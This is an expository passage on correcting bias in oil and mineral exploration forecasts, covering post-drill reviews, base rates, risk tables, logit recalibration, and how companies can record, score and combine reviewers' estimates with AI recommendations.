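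Both sides could be right if a few large companies have improved and the rest have not. *Post-Appraisal* attributes good calibration to having enough independent forecasts to study. A company drilling three wells a year doesn't have enough. Companies may also improve at one task before the other. According to *The challenge of unbiased application of risk analysis towards future profitable exploration*, they often learn to estimate the chance of success accurately before they learn to estimate size.

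A third possibility is that explorers learn from an outdated record. Suppose Amoco's success rate rose steadily from 13% in 1991 to 44% in 1996. An explorer who remembered every well from the previous five years would have expected a success rate of about 25% in 1996, far below the actual rate. Milkov notes that success rates across the industry have risen as technology has improved, while explorers' stated chances of success have stayed too low. Accurate memories of old dry holes would produce this pattern even if no single failure were especially vivid.

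### Testing the reviews for bias

People who know how a well turned out tend to feel they could have predicted it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. After Romney-1, a team member might sincerely recall having worried about the volcanic rock, even though the forecast written before drilling named the source rock as the main risk. Bond and colleagues recommend that assurance teams give written feedback within about a week of each pre-drill review, because years can pass between a forecast and its result.

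In Norway, operators submit their forecast together with the result, six months after the well, so a company could adjust the forecast in hindsight to look better. The forecast sizes they reported were still far too high, so companies can't have hidden much of their error this way, but filing forecasts before drilling would remove the doubt.

Reviews of dry holes also invite outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result, because reviewers can always find something to blame. If a dome is dry, the review may well find that its seal leaked, but seals with a 0.6 chance of holding should leak four times in ten. One leak doesn't show that 0.6 was too high or that approving the well was a mistake.

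Studying only failures makes the problem worse because it leaves out the seals that held. *Prospect Risk Assessment*, an abstract on Amoco's methods, describes reviews of every exploration well, including successes, that also re-examined the reasoning behind each forecast. In year 7, Amoco discovered a faulty depth conversion because it had found more than it forecast, and a review limited to disappointments could have missed the error. *Turning dry holes* reports that published papers have the opposite bias, describing many discoveries and hardly any failed wells.

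A company could test its reviewers for outcome bias using the files of old wells. One group, who don't know the results, would see each file as it stood before drilling and judge whether the decision was sound. Another group would judge the same files with the results attached. If the second group rated the decisions behind dry holes lower than the first group did, that would show outcome bias in the reviews.

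### What to record when AI advised the well

A post-drill review normally compares one forecast with one result. When an AI advised on the well, there are at least two forecasts, the AI's and the reviewer's, and the final number may match neither. Suppose the AI gave a prospect a 20% chance of success, a reviewer lowered it to 14% because of an old dry hole, and the committee approved the well at 17%. If the company records only the 17%, it can't learn whether the reviewer's changes helped, however many wells it drills.

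The file should therefore contain the AI's original estimate for each factor and for size, the version of the model, and the date when its training data ended. It should also record every change a person made, the reason for it, any earlier well that influenced it, and whether that well was in the training data. Companies already do something similar when people disagree. According to Bond and colleagues, when a project team rejects its assurance team's advice, the company usually keeps the project team's numbers but documents the difference for the decision-maker.

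The reasons behind an estimate matter because a pessimistic number can look accurate by luck. If someone lowered the estimated chance of an effective seal because they remembered a past failure, but the well was dry because there was no reservoir, the memory did not help predict the result.

Milkov knows of no company that tracks how well its individual explorers forecast, and he recommends relying on those with proven records. But recording reviewers' names gives them a reason to reject good prospects if a dry hole counts against them. Scoring people over many forecasts, and never on a single well, would reduce that pressure.

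The AI's developers need more detail from a review than the word "dry". A model trained on that label alone would learn that the Rakopi target holds no oil, even though its highest part remains untested. A more useful record would list the reservoir, trap and source rock as present and the lateral seal as unknown. Such detail matters even more in mineral exploration, where labelled examples are scarce, as Bennamoun describes. A barren hole can supply one if the record includes which metals the laboratory tested for and how deep the drill went.

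ExxonMobil could keep such a record from the start. Williams reports that the company disclosed its four AI-flagged opportunities off Guyana on an earnings call for the second quarter of 2026. For each one that goes to review, ExxonMobil could file the AI's estimate and the reviewers' changes before deciding whether to drill. It should keep the file even if the reviewers reject the prospect, because another company may later drill it and supply the result.

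## Correcting the reviewer's estimate before the decision

Post-drill reviews show a company how its past forecasts went wrong, but the company benefits only if it corrects the next forecast before committing money. It can adjust the forecast itself or change how people make it. Researchers have tested few of these methods in exploration, so much of the evidence comes from medicine, classrooms and online experiments.

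### Starting from the base rate

In his study of Lundin's wells, Milkov recommends that explorers learn the base rates relevant to their prospects and use them in each evaluation. A team would start from the success rate of comparable wells and adjust it only for features that distinguish discoveries from dry holes.

Suppose 30% of comparable wells succeeded. Before drilling, a certain seismic signal had appeared at 60% of the discoveries and 20% of the dry holes, and the new prospect has it too. The calculation uses odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

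(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.60 / 0.20) ≈ 1.29

Odds of 1.29 give a PoS of 1.29 / 2.29, or 56%. A prospect without the signal would have odds of (0.30 / 0.70) × (0.40 / 0.80) ≈ 0.21, a PoS of 18%.

The same calculation limits how much a remembered failure should count. Suppose a reviewer recalls several dry holes on prospects bounded by a fault, and the new prospect has such a fault. If 50% of all dry holes and 40% of discoveries had one, the fault multiplies the odds of success by only 0.8, which lowers the PoS from 30% to about 26%. A bigger cut would require evidence that discoveries rarely had such faults, which the reviewer can't get from remembering dry holes.

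Peel and Brooks use the past success rate to check a team's estimate when the team has good information about its prospect, and as the estimate itself when the team has almost none. Their example is a trap sealed by a salt weld, a surface where the salt between two rock layers has been squeezed out. Surveys show these welds poorly. If three of four similar welds held, Laplace's formula gives a 4/6, or 67%, chance that this one will seal the trap, and the team multiplies that by its own estimates for the other factors.

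Base rates can mislead when someone picks the comparison wells to suit a conclusion. A reviewer who dislikes a prospect can usually find a group of similar wells that did badly, so the company should choose the group before anyone scores the prospect. Teams can also count the same evidence twice, for instance by treating two seismic signals from the same layer of gas as independent.

Managers can compare a whole portfolio's estimates with past drilling results. *Base Rate Neglect* (2017) describes portfolios whose average probability of success is far from the recent success rate in the same basin, or whose expected volumes are far above those of recent discoveries. If 20 prospects average 29% in a play where 45% of wells succeed, the team is forecasting about six discoveries, whereas the past success rate would give nine. This comparison reveals the error in the portfolio as a whole but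 doesn't show which prospects were misjudged.

### Risk tables

With a risk table, reviewers estimate a probability from fixed criteria rather than choosing a number freely. Milkov published a version in 2015, and *Lookup Tables for Estimation of the Probability of Geological Success*, a 2014 conference abstract, describes the one used at Sasol Petroleum International. The Sasol table covers six factors: structure, the type of reservoir rock, how well the reservoir would flow, seal, mature source rock and migration. For each factor, the team considers evidence from data, such as wells and surveys, and from models, such as maps of where source rock became hot enough to produce oil. The probability assigned to a factor can be as high as 1.0 if both kinds of evidence are favourable and as low as 0.05 if both are unfavourable. The six probabilities are multiplied to give the probability of geological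 success (PoS).

With such a table, a reviewer who remembers a dry hole can lower only the factor it bears on, and only as far as the criteria allow. The reviewer could no longer take an eighth off every factor out of general pessimism. The table also permits a factor of 1.0, which helps to avoid "Death by 0.9".

According to the abstract, the tables reduce subjectivity and make different teams more consistent, but the abstract reports no comparison with drilling results. Consistent teams can still be wrong, because if the values in the table are too low, every prospect's estimate will have the same error. But the company can then fix the error by changing one table instead of persuading dozens of people.

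AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, advises teams to spend most of their time on the lowest factors. Raising a factor from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the PoS by a third, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by an eighth.

### Recalibrating the stated chance

If a company's forecasts have a steady error, it can correct them with a formula and leave everyone's habits alone. A standard choice is

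logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the stated PoS, p′ is the corrected one, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Using odds keeps p′ below 100%. Multiplying Mexico's forecasts by 58/35 instead would turn a stated 70% into 116%.

Changing a moves all the forecasts up or down. A value of b above 1 spreads them apart, and a value between 0 and 1 pulls them together. With b = 1, moving Mexico's average from 35% to 58% requires

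a = ln(0.58 / 0.42) − ln(0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 0.94

Adding 0.94 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.56. A stated PoS of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.64, so the corrected PoS is about 39%.

The formula fits the Mexican data well. The 46 wells with lower forecasts had an average PoS of 25%, which the formula converts to 46%, their actual success rate. The other 34 averaged 48%, which it converts to 70%, compared with an actual success rate of 74%. But the value of a comes from these same wells, so a fair test would need new ones. Even with 80 wells, the 95% range for a runs from about 0.5 to 1.4, so a stated 20% could correspond to anything from 29% to 50%.

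Applying the same method to the other look-back records gives different corrections.

| Record | Value of a | A stated 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2005–2018 | 0.46 | 28% |
| Norway, 1990–2002 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Mexico, 2019–2021 | 0.94 | 39% |
| Lundin, Norway, 2011–2015 | 1.13 | 44% |

A correction learned in one basin can therefore make forecasts less accurate in another. ExxonMobil's forecasts were already close to its success rate of around 50%, and Mexico's correction would turn a stated 50% into 72%. Geologists may also start giving lower numbers if they know that the company will raise them, so the company should keep the original forecasts and recalculate a when new results arrive. It should correct the size estimates at the same time, since the two errors can offset each other.

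Recalibration can't improve the ranking of prospects, because any positive b leaves them in the same order. Lundin gave its discoveries an average PoS of 25% and its dry holes 27%. The correction in the table raises these to about 51% and 53%, so the dry holes still have the higher average. The formula can correct the estimates if bad memories lower all of them by a similar amount, but it can't help if the reviewer marks down the wrong prospects.

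### What a correction did for production forecasts

The best test of such corrections in the oil industry concerns production rather than discovery. *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) studied 71 Norwegian oil fields that started producing between 1995 and 2020. When companies decide to develop a field, they give the authorities a low, an average and a high forecast of its output. Over the first five years, output was about 20% below the average forecast. After four years, about 40% of fields were below the low forecast, when only 10% should have been.

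Nesvold and Bratvold tried two kinds of correction. The first multiplied the companies' forecasts by factors learned from other fields. For years two to five, this meant multiplying the average forecast by 0.7 to 0.9 and making the range much wider. The second replaced the companies' production profiles with the shape of output at 19 abandoned fields, scaled to the total oil expected from the new field.

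They cross-validated the factors, calculating them from nine-tenths of the fields, applying them to the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every field had been in the test group. The corrections removed the average optimism, and the wider ranges contained about the right share of results. The simple forecast from abandoned fields scored better than the companies' original forecasts and only slightly worse than the corrected ones. Detailed modelling had apparently added little, though the simple forecast still relied on the companies' estimates of total oil.

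The correction worked less well when applied to later fields. Forecasts corrected with factors learned from fields that started up in 1995–2013 were still too optimistic, because the companies' bias had, if anything, become worse.

Exploration companies can use this method but not these correction factors, which apply to forecasts of annual oil production from fields already discovered. Those forecasts were too high, whereas stated chances of discovery have mostly been too low. Multiplying Mexico's average PoS of 35% by 0.8 would give 28%, even further from the actual success rate of 58%.

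### Recording the reviewer's estimate first

If a reviewer sees an AI's 20% probability of success (PoS) before settling on their own estimate, nobody can know what the reviewer would have said alone. Writing down the reviewer's PoS first takes almost no time and preserves that information. It is less clear whether doing so also leads to better decisions.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, people made their own estimate before seeing an AI's. In their final estimates, they gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was more accurate than their own and 0.30 when it was less accurate. This is encouraging, because they could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent. But geologists can't check advice against the rock before drilling, as pathologists can against the tissue.

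Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested a situation closer to that of a reviewer who remembers a well missing from the AI's data. They had 752 people predict hiring decisions from job applicants' scores for education and experience. Halfway through, the researchers also gave participants a score for personality fit and told them the AI didn't have it. Everyone recorded a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change it.

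The extra score raised the accuracy of final decisions by 18.2 percentage points when participants saw only the AI's recommendation. When they also saw its reasoning, the gain was 16.2 points for a short version and 15.0 for a long one. The reasoning had made people agree with the AI more often, even though they knew what information it lacked. Recording a decision first didn't prevent this. A company could hold back the AI's reasoning until the reviewer has written down any facts the AI might be missing, though Chen and colleagues didn't test that order.

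Reviewers can also influence the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) is about doctors who share their assessments with an AI, and its title states the finding. If a geologist tells an AI about a painful dry hole before asking for a PoS, the answer may already include the geologist's pessimism. The geologist could then mistake it for independent confirmation.

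Asking for the human judgement first takes time. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight professionals mark brief disturbances in sleep recordings. They counted more accurately when they used the AI to check their finished work than when they had it from the start, but they took longer, and most preferred having it from the start. The sample was very small, and the extra time matters less for a committee that has months to study a prospect.

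A bigger problem is that people defend what they have written down. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten sets of decisions, including medical diagnoses and judgements of fake news. People who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. A reviewer who has just written down 10% because of an old failure may be equally slow to change it.

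### Asking for a reason and a new fact

A company could also require reviewers to explain their decisions. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this with students who had written a short proposal for a data analysis. An AI gave each student eight suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed. One cited an invented theory, and another recommended irrelevant data. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to justify every choice in writing.

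Students who had to write justifications accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones (86% compared with 81%), so the requirement didn't make them reject suggestions indiscriminately. The comparison covered 129 students in one course, and many of the justifications were superficial.

The students had to justify acceptances as well as rejections. If a company requires reasons only for rejections, reviewers may approve bad recommendations to avoid the paperwork.

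Giving a reason can also become a formality. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* counts how doctors responded to 1,243 computer alerts about patients with high blood pressure and kidney disease. The doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and had to choose a reason from a list. In 88% of the overrides, they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". These may have been sensible plans, but they don't show that the alert was wrong, just as "needs more data" wouldn't show that an AI recommendation in exploration was wrong.

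A stricter rule would require a specific fact that the AI didn't use and that a colleague can check. An example is "The well to the east missed the trap, but the database lists it as a fair test", which would probably raise the probability of success. "Faults like this have leaked before" would not qualify if those wells are already in the AI's data.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports this rule with a mathematical argument. It recommends asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only they have, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. A complete forecast repeats what the algorithm has already covered and adds human inconsistency to all of it. Someone who knows nothing new can answer the narrower question with zero.

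People don't seem to make this distinction unprompted. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) hypothesize that people average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not they know something valuable. A reviewer who did this would give too little weight to an unpublished dry hole and too much to a vague bad feeling.

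To answer the question about adjustment, reviewers need to know what information the AI used, but seeing it first would make their own estimate less independent. A company can therefore have the reviewer record a probability of success (PoS) first, then look at the AI's estimate and the list of wells behind it, and finally propose a change based on a specific fact.

A new-fact rule could exclude real expertise that people can't yet put into words, such as that of the nurses who recognised infections before they could explain how. A reviewer with a strong but unexplained worry could ask a colleague to examine the feature that caused it, and leave the PoS unchanged until the colleague reports back. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule in exploration.

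### Combining independent estimates

Averaging the AI's estimate with a reviewer's can cancel some of their errors, but only if the errors differ. If two estimates are equally accurate and unbiased, and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them multiplies the typical error by √((1 + r) / 2). This reduces the typical error by 29% if the errors are uncorrelated, but by less than 3% if their correlation is 0.9.

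*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) gives an extreme example from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions. In one comparison, human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.985. Recalibrating the human forecasts cut their mean squared error from 0.514 to 0.154, and combining them with the AI's forecasts left it at 0.154. An exploration AI that learned from a company's own geologists may share many of their mistakes, so recalibrating a reviewer's estimate could also improve accuracy more than combining it with the AI's.

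Milkov thinks the pooled opinion of explorers may give a better probability of success (PoS) than individual estimates. But if everyone remembers the same famous failure, averaging their estimates will preserve its effect.

Berger and colleagues tested a different way to combine judgements. A person and an AI decide separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this method with existing decisions by 1,229 people. It was more accurate in all ten datasets than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

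The gain depended on how often the AI was right. The method did 10.4 points better than AI advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. If those gaps stayed the same, the AI would have to be right more than about 53% of the time for the method to do better overall. In these datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time.

Exploration may not meet the conditions for this method. The method did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time. The explorers in Milkov's survey were also only slightly better than chance at yes-or-no forecasts. If every prospect has a 20% chance of success, the best yes-or-no forecast is always "dry", even for prospects that a company should drill.

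A second reviewer would be more useful for questions with a clearer answer, such as whether a fault cuts through the trap. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior experts for this role. In exploration, the senior expert may have been at the same failed well as the first reviewer, so someone from another team might be a better choice.

### Scoring the AI, the reviewer and the combination

A company has to score all the estimates on the same wells to find out which one to trust. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with a discovery counted as 1 and a dry hole as 0. A lower score means the forecast was closer to the result.

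Suppose an AI correctly gives every prospect a 20% chance of success, and a reviewer influenced by memories of past failures always lowers it to 14%. On a dry hole, the AI's squared error is 0.040 and the reviewer's is about 0.020. On a discovery, the AI's is 0.640 and the reviewer's is about 0.740. Over many wells, the AI averages 0.160 and the reviewer about 0.164, so the AI is more accurate. But the reviewer's error is smaller on every dry hole, which is about four wells in five, so colleagues who judge each override by the next result will usually conclude that the reviewer was right.

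The average scores are so close that a company would need about 1,400 wells to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Larger disagreements would take fewer wells to detect.

Scores should also show whether the reviewer adds anything to the AI's estimate. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) similarly examines whether and how college advisers who work with an algorithm use information that the algorithm lacks. An exploration company could take all the prospects that its AI gave about a 20% chance of success and compare those whose estimates the reviewers raised with those whose estimates they lowered. If the first group succeeds more often, the reviewers have useful information that the AI lacks, and the company should keep their input even if it has to recalibrate their numbers.

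### Finding out about rejected prospects

These scores leave out the prospects that reviewers rejected and nobody drilled. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) calls this gap the selective labels problem. The paper solves it by randomly choosing which cases people judge with the AI's recommendation and which without.

In exploration, two randomly assigned groups of prospects would contain about the same number of potential discoveries. If reviewers drilled 20 wells in each group and made eight discoveries with AI and five without it, they must also have missed about three fewer discoveries with AI. The company could learn this without drilling any rejected prospect, but with so few wells the difference could easily be due to chance.

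Wells drilled by other companies sometimes supply the missing results. When an explorer surrenders a licence, it could keep its files on the prospects it rejected there and check them every year against newly published well results. A later well counts as a test of a rejected prospect only if it reached the same target.

Wells that other companies later drill on rejected prospects will make the rejections look worse than they were, because those companies also choose where to drill. Suppose 100 rejected prospects have an average 10% chance of a discovery. A new survey picks out ten with a 30% chance, and the next company drills those and makes three discoveries. Judging from these wells, the original reviewers seem to have turned down prospects with a 30% chance, although the other 90 averaged less than 8%.

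A company can avoid this distortion by drilling a random sample of its own rejected targets. This is most realistic in mineral exploration, where a short hole can cost a tiny fraction of what an offshore well does. The sample must be random because reviewers asked to choose would probably pick the rejected targets they liked best. The holes must also test the idea properly, which the old holes at Fontenoy did not do for platinum.

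A small sample can reveal only large mistakes. If ten targets drawn at random from the rejected ones are all barren, the success rate among the rejected targets could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten barren holes would happen about 5% of the time. Thirty barren holes would lower that limit to about 10%. But one good find in the first ten would be a reason to look again at the rest.

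In oil, the cheapest prospects to sample are those just below the threshold. With the dome's costs, a prospect with a 10% chance of success loses $10 million on average, but one with an 11% chance loses only $5 million. A company could occasionally pick one of these at random to drill, accepting the expected loss in order to check its reviewers. It would still have to afford a $60 million dry hole about nine times in ten.

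### Why companies would need to pool their records

Suppose a company receives 20 AI recommendations a year and its reviewers reject five of them. Later drilling, by the company or someone else, tests one of those five. The company therefore gets one result a year for judging its reviewers' rejections.

Suppose the AI gave each rejected prospect a 20% chance, while the reviewers thought the chance was 5%. Even with a disagreement this large, if the reviewers were right, the company would need about 42 results to have roughly an 80% chance of showing that the AI's figure was too high. At one result a year, that would take about 42 years. Twenty similar companies that pooled their records would need about two years, provided the later wells were a fair sample of the prospects the reviewers had rejected.

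Pooling already works for simpler comparisons. Westwood has size estimates from before and after drilling for 220 discoveries made since 2008, and 78% of the discoveries were smaller than the middle pre-drill estimate.

Override records pooled across companies would be harder to compare, because companies use different AI models and define success differently. They could show whether reviewers generally improve on AI recommendations, but not whether one company's reviewers do. Companies would also worry about revealing their prospects to competitors. Anonymizing the records is one way to address this. For the production study, Norway's regulator gave Nesvold and Bratvold the forecasts on condition that the fields and operators stayed anonymous.
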